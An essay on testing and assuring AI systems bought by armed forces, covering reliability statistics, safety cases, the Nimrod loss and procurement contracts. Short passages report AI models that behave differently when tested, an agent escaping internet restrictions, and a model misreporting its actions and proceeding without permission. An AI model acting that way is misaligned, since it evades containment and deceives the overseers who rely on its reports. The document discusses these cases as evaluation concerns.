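These times are so long partly because a flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second and the tests run no faster than real time. If a system received one input a day and engineers could test one every tenth of a second, the wait would fall to 1.3 years. The army's detector can also process recorded footage faster than a drone can film it, but testing is limited by the supply of new footage for which the army knows the right answers.

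Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which treat a probability as a degree of belief that changes with evidence. If an observer with no prior view of a program's failure rate sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). The odds of it surviving another t₀ hours are therefore even. Like Butler and Finelli, they assume that failures occur at random at a constant rate and that the test resembles actual use. By the same formula, after 3,000 clean vehicles the army has only even odds that the next 3,000 will also be clean.

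The best-known calculation of how much testing an AI system needs, in Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), concerns self-driving cars. It uses the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they do no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If self-driving cars caused 20% fewer deaths, they would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating an improvement at 95% confidence, and 215 billion miles if they caused 5% fewer.

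*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that Kalra and Paddock's study and similar ones used the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection does not affect the 275-million-mile figure, which Kalra and Paddock derived from the binomial distribution. It matters little for the 11-billion-mile figure, because nearly 100 people would die over that distance, enough for the normal distribution to be fairly accurate.

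The army's limit of 1 in 1,000 is much easier to test. On a road with 300 civilian vehicles an hour, it allows about one error every three hours. Ashmore (2014), writing from a British defence laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one useful case, though probably not in all. If they only follow a standard when they could measure reliability, they may miss chances to reduce risk.

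### Where the calculation fails

The rule of three applies only to the kind of traffic the army sampled. Littlewood and Strigini write that engineers cannot test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. They describe treating a doubtful assumption cautiously, by supposing that the system fails whenever the assumption is false. If 1% of the civilian vehicles on a new road belong to types missing from the test footage, the software might mislabel all of them. After testing 2,995 vehicles without an error, the army could then claim only that the error rate was below about 1.1%. If the missing types made up just 0.1% of civilian vehicles, they would use up the whole limit of 1 in 1,000.

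The trials also have to be independent, and thirty frames of one van are closer to one trial than to thirty. Suppose the 3,000 test vehicles include 100 from each of 30 villages, and that vehicles in the same village look alike. As a rough correction, survey statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)·ρ, where m is the number of vehicles per village and ρ is the correlation between results within a village. If ρ is 0.1, the 3,000 vehicles count as about 275 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 90. If the army instead films 10 vehicles in each of 300 villages, the limit is about 1 in 530.

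Correlation also makes a second detector less useful as a check on the first. If each mislabels 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will mislabel the same vehicle in one case in a million. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran a million test cases on 27 versions of a program, and the versions failed together far more often than independent versions would have. Two detectors trained on similar footage may well mislabel the same tractor.

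Random testing cannot put an upper limit on how often software will fail against an enemy who looks for its flaws. If one paint pattern in a million makes the software mistake a tank for a lorry, random tests will almost certainly miss it, but an enemy who discovers it can use it every day. The army can pay specialists to look for such patterns, but if they find none, it learns only that any such pattern is hard to find with their skill, time and access. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends adversarial testing among other methods, but it covers only systems that act physically, so it would not cover software that only advises an analyst.

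Some models may also behave differently when they detect a test. This possibility was the AI Security Institute's main reservation about its own results for GPT-6 Astra. If a model would behave well in any test it recognised, however it behaved in use, no number of clean results from such tests would give the buyer information about its behaviour in use. The army's detector only classifies images and probably cannot change its behaviour in this way, but an agent built on a language model might. The buyer of such an agent can compare its behaviour in announced tests with its behaviour in the logs of ordinary work.

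### Ways to get more from limited testing

Simulated trials cost little, and the National Academies say synthetic data can fill gaps where real data are scarce or hard to collect. But if a detector judges a million simulated vehicles without an error, the limit of 3 in a million on its error rate applies only in the simulator. The army has to check that the detector makes the same errors on real vehicles as on simulated ones, and a check on 3,000 real vehicles could easily miss a difference in error rate of 1 in 1,000. Errors found in simulation are often more useful than error-free results, because engineers can try to reproduce them with real vehicles.

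In stress testing, engineers expose a product to harsher conditions than it will meet in use. This works for bridges, because one that carries 60 tonnes will also carry 40. Littlewood and Strigini warn that software usually lacks this continuity, so they value stress tests mainly as a way to find faults. Fog and poor video may come close to such stresses for a detector, but an unusual truck can cause it to make an error even in perfect light.

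The army can, however, concentrate its trials where it expects errors. Suppose farm machines make up 2% of traffic. If the army tests 1,500 of them without an error, their error rate is below 0.2%, and they add at most 4 errors per 100,000 vehicles to the overall rate. The army would have to film about 75,000 vehicles in ordinary traffic to find that many farm machines. To use this shortcut, it must know the share of farm machines on the roads it will watch, and it must still test the other 98% of traffic separately.

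Bayesian methods let a buyer add earlier evidence to a new test. In a simple version of Littlewood and Strigini's model, the earlier evidence counts as b trials without a failure, and the upper limit on the failure rate after n new clean trials becomes 3/(n + b). To claim a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 after testing 3,000 vehicles, the army would need earlier evidence worth about 297,000 clean trials. Littlewood and Strigini insist that such strong prior beliefs need a scientific basis, and they doubt that a supplier's good record provides one. If all eight of a supplier's earlier products met their targets, an observer with no other information should give the ninth a 90% chance of doing so.

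Prior evidence can also lower confidence in an error-free test result. Suppose the limit is 1 mislabeled civilian vehicle in 1,000, and 90 of every 100 detectors on the market slightly exceed it, while the other 10 mislabel 1 in 10,000. If each detector had to classify 2,995 civilian vehicles without error, about 4 or 5 of the worse detectors and about 7 of the better ones would pass. More than a third of the detectors that passed would therefore exceed the limit, although the test had 95% confidence.

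Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect expert judgement to remain important because people can rarely be certain of a safety claim. The remaining doubt can matter more than the claimed error rate. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a detector mislabels at most 1 vehicle in 10,000 but has no idea how often it errs if that claim is false. In the worst case, the chance of an error on the next vehicle is about 1%, almost all due to the expert's 1% doubt.

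A cautious limit can also lead to a bad decision. After 3,000 clean vehicles, the limit is 1 in 1,000, but an observer with no prior view would expect a rate of about 1 in 3,000. If the army's analysts mislabel 1 in 2,000 working unaided, they look better than the software when it is judged by the limit, but worse when it is judged by the expected rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using the full range of likely rates in such decisions, and being "candid" instead of "conservative".

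### Staged fielding and narrower conditions

Kalra and Paddock proposed pilot studies because test driving alone could not prove self-driving cars safe before their release. Waymo's taxis in American cities had covered about 220 million miles without a human driver by March 2026. That is less than the 275 million needed to show that they match the human death rate, even with no deaths. But serious injuries are more common than deaths, and Waymo reports 94% fewer crashes causing them than human drivers would have had. Its figures imply about 3 such crashes instead of about 50. A difference that large can be detected in far fewer miles than a 20% reduction in deaths.

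The evidence is weaker for a single city. Waymo (2026) estimates that human drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the first 5.4 million miles that its taxis drove in Atlanta. The taxis had none, according to ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data*. Drivers no safer than average would have had a 30% chance of the same result. Waymo's reductions in airbag deployments and in injuries of any severity were statistically significant in Atlanta, but they support a claim about serious crashes only if milder crashes predict severe ones.

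The army could first run its software while analysts work as usual without seeing the labels, and then compare the results. Wrong labels would harm nobody at this stage. Later, the army could show the labels to a few analysts on one road, and add roads as long as the results stay good. Littlewood and Strigini's formula can guide the size of each step. After 30,000 clean vehicles, the chance that the next 30,000 will also be clean is 50%, but for the next 3,000 it is 91%.

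Staged fielding produces evidence only if somebody finds the errors. If the army discovers only one in ten labelling errors, 30,000 vehicles without a known error provide only as much evidence as 3,000 error-free trials. According to the National Academies, Air Force platforms will have to record their sensor data and send it back in usable form, which is difficult where connections are poor. Retraining the model also restarts the count of trials, unless the army has grounds for carrying over some of the earlier evidence.

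Narrower operating conditions make a representative sample easier to collect. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) observes that no system is dependable under all conditions, so a claim has to state where it applies. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's record comes only from urban roads the company had already mapped. If the army limits its detector to paved roads in daylight, it can leave snow and night footage out of the test. It still needs to test 2,995 vehicles without a failure to support a failure-rate limit of 1 in 1,000, and it must ensure that no unit uses the software after dark.

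### Setting the budget from the harm

The aviation target can be worked out from the harm to a whole fleet. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours gives about a 10% chance of at least one such failure among 1,000 aircraft in 30 years. The army can work backwards in the same way. Let N be the number of civilian vehicles the software will judge in a year, h the chance that a wrong label leads to an attack, and H the number of such attacks a year that the army is prepared to defend as a limit. The highest acceptable error rate is H/(N·h), and by the rule of three the army needs

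n = 3·N·h/H

civilian vehicles without an error.

Suppose the software will judge 2 million civilian vehicles a year. Analysts let through 1 in 50 wrong labels, and 1 in 20 of those leads to an attack, so h, the share of wrong labels that lead to an attack, is 1 in 1,000. If the software's error rate is 1 in 1,000, the army would expect 2,000 wrong labels and two attacks on civilian vehicles a year. If its limit is one attack in ten years, the error rate must be below 1 in 20,000. To show this, the software must label 60,000 civilian vehicles without an error, or about 155,000 if the army allows three errors so that good software has a fair chance of passing.

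The army has to measure h too. It could insert 500 wrong labels into the analysts' ordinary work and count how many they pass on. If they pass on 10, the true value of h could be anywhere from about 1% to 3.6%. Using the upper figure raises the requirement from 60,000 vehicles to about 108,000.

It would cost €180,000 to film and label 60,000 vehicles at €3 each. It may be cheaper to depend less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini report that British guidelines for nuclear power never let engineers assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants use separate safety mechanisms. If the army requires confirmation from another source before any attack, and this stops nine in ten of the attacks that wrong labels would otherwise cause, it needs to test only 6,000 vehicles, for €18,000. The source has to be independent of the footage, because a second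 analyst looking at the same blurred truck may make the same mistake. If the army has no such source and can afford to test only 6,000 vehicles, it can start by using the software on a tenth of the traffic and expand as it collects more evidence.

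## Asking for an assurance case and judging it

An error-free test on 60,000 civilian vehicles supports the army's limit of one mistaken attack in ten years only if analysts catch most of the wrong labels, units use the software only where the test applies, and the supplier delivers the version that the laboratory tested. An assurance case sets out each of these conditions, with the evidence for it, in a structured argument that a reviewer can check step by step. When the argument is about safety, engineers call it a safety case. Britain's health service requires one for clinical software, and British defence has its own rules for AI in JSP 936.

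### The parts of a case

The top claim is the statement that the whole case has to support. In the drone purchase, it might read: "When trained analysts use version 3 of the software on paved roads in the two listed regions, wrong labels lead to an average of no more than one attack on a civilian vehicle every ten years." The version, users, roads and regions are the operating conditions.

Below the top claim come sub-claims, each narrow enough for somebody to support with evidence.

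| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The software labels fewer than 1 civilian vehicle in 20,000 as military | An outside laboratory's test on 60,000 civilian vehicles without an error |
| At most 1 wrong label in 1,000 leads to an attack | A trial with planted wrong labels, and records of how commanders confirm targets |
| The software judges at most 2 million civilian vehicles a year | Flight plans and traffic counts |
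| Units use the software only in the listed conditions | A lock that switches it off elsewhere, and usage logs |
| The delivered version is the one the laboratory tested | A digital fingerprint of the model file |

The argument is the reasoning by which the sub-claims together establish the top claim. Here it is mostly multiplication, 2,000,000 × 1/20,000 × 1/1,000 = 0.1 attacks a year. The last two sub-claims aren't part of the calculation, but without them the figures might apply to a different model or road.

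Engineers often draw a case as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which comes from the University of York, rectangles hold the claims, parallelograms hold the reasoning that breaks a claim into smaller ones, and circles hold the evidence. The Claims, Arguments and Evidence notation has much the same parts in different shapes. A diagram makes unsupported claims easy to spot, but for a case as small as this one, the table works just as well.

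### Attacking the case

A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false or why the evidence might not support it. Suppose a reviewer notices that the laboratory filmed all 60,000 vehicles between April and October, and that a fifth of the year's traffic moves on snow-covered roads. If the software mislabels 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000 in snow, it will produce 400 wrong labels in winter and up to 80 in the rest of the year. At 1 attack per 1,000 wrong labels, that makes up to 0.48 attacks a year, or almost one every two years.

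Nobody has shown that the software does this badly in snow, but nothing in the case rules it out. The supplier can answer the defeater by testing 60,000 more vehicles in snow without an error, for another €180,000, or the army can remove snow from the operating conditions and extend the lock to cover it. If the supplier instead retrains the model on winter footage, the summer results may no longer apply to the new version. A senior officer could also accept the risk, but the army would then have to rewrite the top claim, because the evidence no longer supports it. A letter from the supplier's engineers saying that snow should make no difference would not answer the defeater.

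The second sub-claim also has a weakness, because the trial with planted labels does not rule out that analysts pass on 3.6% of wrong labels instead of 2%. That would raise the expected number of attacks from 0.1 to 0.18 a year, even without snow. Other defeaters are not statistical. For example, a single field-trial report that the software always labels a common type of ambulance as military would be enough to reopen the first sub-claim.

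Some doubt remains even when every known defeater has an answer. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each of the five sub-claims, the chance that all five are true is between 75% and 95%, depending on how much the doubts overlap. With 20 sub-claims, the range is 0% to 95%. In its guidebook for testing autonomous systems, the Department of Defense lists the difficulty of assessing overall confidence as a drawback of assurance cases. Buyers should therefore distrust a single confidence figure for a whole case, and should not assume that a larger diagram means a stronger argument.

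### York's method for machine learning

The guidebook recommends a method called AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published it in 2021. It covers the part of a safety case that concerns a trained model, and divides the work into six stages. In each stage, developers fill in a ready-made argument pattern with their evidence.

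1. **Scoping.** Developers start from the hazards that a safety analysis of the whole system has identified, and work out what the model has to contribute to controlling them. In the drone purchase, this is where the limit of 1 in 20,000 enters.
2. **Safety requirements.** They translate that limit into terms an engineer can build and test, such as how small, blurred or badly lit a vehicle may be before the limit stops applying. They then check that a model meeting these requirements would really control the hazard.
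3. **Data.** They specify what the data must cover and collect separate sets for training, internal testing and final verification. For each set they have to justify that it is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. **Training.** They choose a type of model, train it, test it internally and record the reasons for their choices.
5. **Verification.** People independent of the development team check the model against its safety requirements, using data that the team has not seen.
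6. **Deployment.** Developers put the model into the wider system, test it there and show how the system copes when the model is wrong or receives footage from outside its operating conditions.

Engineers should discover the missing winter footage in the third stage, when they can still film another season before training the final model, but only if somebody listed winter among the operating conditions in the first stage. AMLAS takes its hazards from an analysis that developers carry out elsewhere, so a hazard they miss there is likely to stay missing. Hawkins and colleagues set no acceptable error rate, and they wrote mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before going into use. AMLAS therefore suits a vehicle detector well but needs more adaptation for an agent built on a language model. A wider assurance case for the whole system also has to cover the behaviour of the drone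 unit's analysts.

### Claims and approvals in US defence

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, start from the whole system. They work at the Pentagon's AI office, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. Every assurance case under their framework has the same top claim: when people use the system within its stated scope, it does what it is meant to do, and its risks stay acceptable from design to disposal. A system must meet both parts of the claim to pass.

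In the first phase, developers start an assurance plan, the document that organises everything else. They describe the need, the system and its foreseeable misuse, identify the AI components, and break the top claim into sub-claims. Before collecting any, they write down what kinds of evidence will count, who will review and accept the case, and how they will monitor the system once it is in use.

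In the second phase, developers repeatedly plan an assessment, carry it out, analyse the results, fix what they found and check the fix. The evidence accumulates in the assurance cases. Each case then needs two approvals. Reviewers examine it first, and then those with authority over the top claim either accept the case or send the developers back to repeat the process. The phase ends with an assured system, an approved plan and a set of cases. The third phase lasts as long as the system is in use, and staff monitor the system, control its versions and reassess it after major changes.

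Kapusta and colleagues want a single assurance case because a system can pass several separate reviews and still be unsafe as a whole. In their example, security testers look for ordinary software flaws and a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts, but nobody checks whether a manipulated image could make the robot move dangerously. In the drone purchase, the equivalent gap would be failing to check whether a paint pattern could make a civilian lorry look military. Kapusta and colleagues also expect a single case to save time, because teams can reuse one another's test results, but they have not measured the saving. They say that developers need more detail before they can apply the framework.

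The framework leaves the most contentious decisions open. It sets no limit on acceptable risk and assigns no roles, and developers set the criteria by which others express their confidence. If an army adopted it unchanged, a supplier could write the standard for its own approval. The army should specify the risk limits, the reviewers and the acceptable kinds of evidence in the tender.

The Department of Defense guidebook adds a requirement to document defeaters (reasons to doubt the case's claims), each with a counterargument or a way to reduce its effect. It also recommends diverse evidence, from tests and simulations to design documents, and recommends that developers build the case alongside the system so that each can improve the other. According to the guidebook, an assurance case should give stakeholders a high level of confidence that the system is trustworthy. That expectation is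 risky because a well-made case can also show that a system is not ready.

### How the Nimrod case became paperwork

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a compartment with no fire suppression. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

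Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, the Nimrod Review, which reported in 2009. In a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, he recalled that the Nimrod safety case had left 40% of the risks without proper mitigation, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. Engineers and crews at the aircraft's home base had no part in it, and very few knew it existed.

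The Review traced the failure to a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Fuel had leaked throughout the 1970s and 1980s, but people had come to regard the leaks as normal. Because they already assumed the aircraft was safe, compiling the safety case became a matter of ticking boxes. The defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the safety case, and the Review held that QinetiQ shared responsibility for the failure, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*.

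Kapusta and colleagues define a system as "assured" once the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in the top claim and have accepted the case. The Nimrod probably met that definition on the day of the PowerPoint session. Their definition of "assurance", however, requires grounds for confidence, and the Nimrod's signatories had few. Since a signature shows only that somebody was satisfied, a buyer has to check those grounds separately.

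Haddon-Cave found similar faults across military safety cases. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote long documents in obscure language, partly to justify their invoices, and gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked that the process had taken place but seldom whether the argument was sound. Lord Cullen had heard similar criticisms of railway safety cases at his inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove crash, which killed 31 people, where one witness called using outside consultants to write them "completely ineffective".

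Diagrams can make this worse. Haddon-Cave described GSN drawings several yards long, and warned that putting "the system is safe" in the top box encourages people to work backwards from that conclusion. Tim Kelly of the University of York, who did much to develop the notation, listed "the illusion of pictures" among seven traps in writing safety cases. Another is the apologetic case, in which writers explain away a design fault because correcting it would cost too much.

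Haddon-Cave still called safety cases invaluable and recommended keeping them. He wanted the armed forces to rename them "risk cases", write them in-house, keep them short and give operators a major role. An army that buys a detector can't write the whole case in-house, because only the supplier knows how it trained the model. The supplier has to write that part. But the army knows its analysts, its roads and its rules for attack, so it should write the parts about them itself, with analysts playing a major role.

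### Confirmation bias and missing evidence

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson argued that the task of writing a safety case itself encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers who have to argue that a system is safe will find reasons why it is. She would rather have them try to show how it could be unsafe, which is the purpose of a hazard analysis. She also pointed out that most publications on safety cases gave opinions or explained how to write one, without testing whether safety cases made anything safer.

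There is still little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Britain has required them from offshore oil and gas operators since the 1990s, after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The same reform brought a new regulator and new technical rules, so it is hard to attribute any later fall in accidents to the safety cases. The Nimrod Review concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft, but this is an inquiry's judgement about one aircraft, made after the cause was known.

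Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby offer the most detailed reply to the charge of bias in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They want case writers to search deliberately for defeaters and keep them in the case, with the answers. A case should be "indefeasible", meaning that its writers have dealt with every credible doubt so thoroughly that no new information is likely to overturn the decision. They have to record any remaining doubts and show that the resulting risk is small.

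Bloomfield and Rushby also ask how well each piece of evidence distinguishes a claim from its opposite. One way to measure this is to divide the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. For example, the claim might be that the software mislabels fewer than 1 civilian vehicle in 20,000 in snow. If the summer result from 60,000 vehicles would have been just as likely whether or not this is true, the ratio is 1 and the result doesn't support the claim.

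A test on 5,000 vehicles in snow gives better evidence, but how much better depends on which alternative error rate is considered. Software with a true error rate of 1 in 100,000 would make no errors in the test 95% of the time. Software with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would do so 0.7% of the time, so an error-free result favours the better software by about 140 to 1. Against software that errs once in 10,000 vehicles, which still breaks the limit, the ratio is only about 1.6. An error-free result would therefore give the army good grounds to rule out very bad software, but almost none to rule out slightly bad software. Authors who want to confirm their claim are tempted to report only the comparison with the 1 in 1,000 rate.

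The method cannot make people honest or imaginative. A supplier that chooses its own defeaters can choose ones it can answer. Independent reviewers help, and Kelly noted that good cases need a skilled critic as much as a skilled author. But QinetiQ's role in the Nimrod case shows that nominal independence is not enough. Leveson's objection therefore justifies giving the search for defeaters to people who gain nothing when the case succeeds. It is a weaker reason for dropping the case altogether, because the army would still have to combine the test result, the analysts' behaviour and the operating conditions, and would do so less openly without a case.

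### Safety cases for frontier models

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, have begun to adopt assurance cases. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out four kinds of argument a developer could make. The developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, or that outside controls will stop it from causing one. If the model is capable of causing a catastrophe and is not fully under control, the developer can argue that it is trustworthy anyway, or rely on the judgement of other AI systems that have earned trust.

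Events at OpenAI in September 2026 show how such arguments can fail. The company paused training of its most capable models after an agent used a gap in its internet restrictions to query a public chatbot. That breach is a defeater for an argument from control. OpenAI then cancelled the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests, Astra was not always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without permission, which undermines an argument from trustworthiness. A developer that withholds a model for such reasons is using its evidence as a safety case requires.

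On 29 September, OpenAI published guidelines for training models more safely and called safety cases an "aspirational north star". According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. OpenAI recommends attacking its own test environments to find gaps, storing records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, and pausing a training run automatically when a monitor raises a serious alarm. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, and not to deployment.

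They also include organisational rules. Staff should write down dissents in advance as imagined failures, and the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist should approve a run. OpenAI would list the remaining risks and investigate incidents afterwards. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi considers this a good list, but not a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. A list of safeguards becomes an argument only when the developer states how much risk it accepts and explains why these safeguards keep the risk below that level.

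In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI reports that it has since introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before each new stage, from research to internal use to public release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Because these bodies belong to OpenAI or the foundation, a buyer should treat their approval as evidence from the supplier.

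*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) aims to rethink the foundations of frontier safety cases. It defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context". The developer of a general-purpose model cannot know every buyer's context. Suppose the army adds a commercial language model that turns each shift's labels into a written report for commanders. The most dangerous error might be shortening "possible military vehicle" to "military vehicle". A developer's safety case about cyberattacks or the model escaping a test environment would not cover this error, so the army would have to test for it.

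The army may lose part of the developer's case by changing how the model runs. OpenAI relies on several layers of protection and monitors its models in most settings where people use them. If the army runs a model on an isolated military network, the developer's monitors may be missing, and every sub-claim that depends on them needs new evidence. The developer's list of remaining risks is easier to reuse. If a developer reports that its model sometimes exceeds its permissions, the army can enter this in its own case as a defeater and ask for the test results for the exact version it will receive.

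### Scoring the system through its case

If the army gives points for a persuasive document, suppliers will hire good writers. It can avoid much of this by tying marks to things that reviewers can check. In the earlier comparison of three bids, safety counted on a scale from 0 to 100 and bids below 60 dropped out. For that purchase, the army might publish these reference points:

| Safety score | What reviewers must find |
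|---|---|
| 40 | A test on civilian vehicles with its conditions stated, but no account of how the software fails |
| 60 | Evidence behind every sub-claim that reviewers can trace to raw results, and no unanswered defeater that could break a published limit |
| 85 | The same, plus an outside laboratory's repeat of the main tests and disclosure of most weaknesses that reviewers found for themselves |

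A page limit prevents bidders from earning marks by volume. They can submit a short assurance case for the model and keep the raw results in a separate archive. The winner can then complete the case with the army.

Some faults should exclude a bid even if its average is good:

- The evidence comes from a different version of the software, and the supplier cannot show that the results carry over.
- A serious hazard has no mitigation, or a reference to a log takes the place of one.
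- The supplier refuses reviewers access to the results behind a central claim.
- The supplier knew of a dangerous weakness and concealed it.

The review team needs an expert in machine learning, a safety engineer and at least one analyst who will use the software. The programme manager should not choose the reviewers, since a rejection could delay the programme, and the army should pay them the same fee whatever they conclude. Many buyers cannot staff such a team. techUK's *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline*, written after a workshop in March 2026, reported that buyers rarely ask for model cards (developers' summaries of a model's properties and limits), largely because most procurement staff cannot interpret them. This finding comes from a trade body and a single workshop, but it suggests that smaller agencies should share reviewers.

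Reviewers can find widespread neglect quickly by picking entries at random and following each to its evidence. If 40% of the entries are faulty, as in the Nimrod case, five random checks have a 92% chance of finding at least one faulty entry. If only 5% are faulty, five checks have a 23% chance, and reviewers need 59 checks for a 95% chance. So they should check every entry where a fault could lead to a death, and sample the rest.

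Suppliers need a separate incentive to disclose weaknesses. Suppose a bid loses 2 marks for a disclosed weakness, and reviewers have a 20% chance of finding an undisclosed one. A supplier that cares only about its expected score will disclose the weakness if the penalty for omitting it is more than 10 marks. If the bid would lose 2 marks either way, the supplier won't disclose it. The penalty must also apply when the supplier didn't know about the weakness but could have found it with reasonable effort, or suppliers will score better by not looking. The army must keep the disclosures secret from rival bidders, and above all from an enemy who could exploit them.

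Reviewers can judge a supplier's disclosure by searching for weaknesses before they read the supplier's list, then scoring the share of the serious ones they found that the supplier had disclosed. If they find 20 serious weaknesses and the supplier had disclosed 15 of them, the supplier scores 75%. This is better than giving marks for the number of weaknesses disclosed, which would lead suppliers to pad their lists with trivial ones, because padding doesn't raise the share.

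The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many serious weaknesses both sides missed. If the supplier disclosed 30, and those are about 75% of the total, the total is about 40. The two sides together have found 35, so about five remain. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. The estimate assumes that the two searches are independent and that all weaknesses are equally easy to find. Both sides tend to find the obvious ones, so five is probably too low.

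A supplier that repairs a disclosed weakness before the final evaluation should get its 2 marks back, but only after reviewers have run the new version on fresh footage. That footage has to include ordinary vehicles as well as the ones that caused problems, because retraining a detector on snow-covered tractors may change how it labels vans in summer.

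## Writing the contract and keeping assurance current

Award criteria stop influencing a supplier once it has won. It then works towards whatever the contract pays for. An army that chose a bid for its safety evidence can still sign a contract that makes the rest of that evidence unprofitable to produce. Even if the evidence is complete, it goes out of date when the supplier changes the model.

### Acceptance tests and payments

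Suppose the army has chosen Bid B under weights of 50/30/20 and signed a contract for €2 million. It will pay €1.6 million when the software finds 85 of 100 military vehicles in a demonstration, and €400,000 when the software passes the final test on civilian vehicles. Preparing for that test, including fixing any problems found along the way, will cost the supplier €500,000. The supplier therefore saves €100,000 by stopping after the first payment, unless the army has another way to make it finish.

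The last payment also has to compensate the supplier for the risk that good software fails the test. Good software has only a 55% chance of passing a test on 2,995 vehicles that allows no errors. If the supplier gets one attempt, the payment has to exceed about €909,000 for its expected value to exceed €500,000. With a longer test that allows three errors, good software passes 93% of the time, and a payment of about €538,000 is enough.

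Late safety evidence also makes it harder for the army to send the software back, because by the time the results arrive, a unit may have used it for months and reorganised its shifts around it. The army can avoid this by accepting the software and putting it into regular use only after it has passed both tests on the unit's own computers.

A small supplier may be unable to wait that long for its money. The army can pay it earlier for safety work, for example €300,000 when an outside laboratory has repeated the supplier's existing tests. Part of each payment should depend on a complete report, whatever the results, because a supplier paid only for good results has a reason to hide bad ones.

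### When a US prototype counts as successful

In the United States, meeting a prototype's success metrics can also make the supplier eligible for a production contract. The Department of Defense (DoD) develops many prototypes under "other transactions", agreements that fall outside the standard federal procurement rules and whose terms the two sides negotiate. According to DoD's *OT Guide* (2023), a prototype project succeeds if the supplier does at least one of three things: meets the project's key technical goals, satisfies the success metrics in the agreement, or achieves a particularly favourable or unexpected result that justifies production.

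*Prototype Other Transactions*, a Defense Acquisition University guide, explains that an official has to record the prototype project's success in writing but can do so before the project ends. DoD may then order production from the same supplier without a new competition, if it held a competition for the prototype and the agreement provided for production.

Suppose the only metric for the drone software is that it finds 90 of 100 military vehicles. An official could declare success while the test on civilian vehicles is still running. DoD allows officials to declare success early so that useful parts of a project can go into production while others remain unfinished. That makes sense for separate parts such as a drone's battery and radio, but the same model identifies both tanks and tractors, so putting it into production to find tanks also brings any errors it makes on tractors.

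The buyer can write the limit on mislabelling into both the technical goals and the metrics. The metrics may include subjective judgements, so reviewers' acceptance of the assurance case can be one of them. But an official could still rely on an unexpectedly good result to justify production, so the agreement should also rule out production until the software has passed the civilian-vehicle test. DoD advises buyers to settle the success criteria and the production price before selecting a prototype for production.

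DoD's guide presents the Global Hawk surveillance drone as a success for short requirements. In 1994, the research agency DARPA used two pages to ask for an aircraft that could reach 60,000 feet and stay up for 24 hours, for no more than $10 million. The contractor could trade other features against each other as long as it kept to the price. Short requirements like these leave engineers room to find good designs, but they also let engineers trade away any safety property that isn't listed.

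*Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that DoD committed over $16 billion to prototypes under these agreements in fiscal year 2024. The agreements have been the default for programmes on DoD's software acquisition pathway since March 2025. JD Supra's *The Rise of OTA in Defense Contracting, Part 5* reports that a November 2025 memorandum signalled a wider mandate. Of 18 weapon systems that GAO examined, 10 planned to switch to standard contracts for production, partly because standard contracts give DoD more insight into costs. The switch also gives the buyer a second chance to add safety terms, although the buyer may have only one supplier to negotiate with by then.

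### What an update does to earlier evidence

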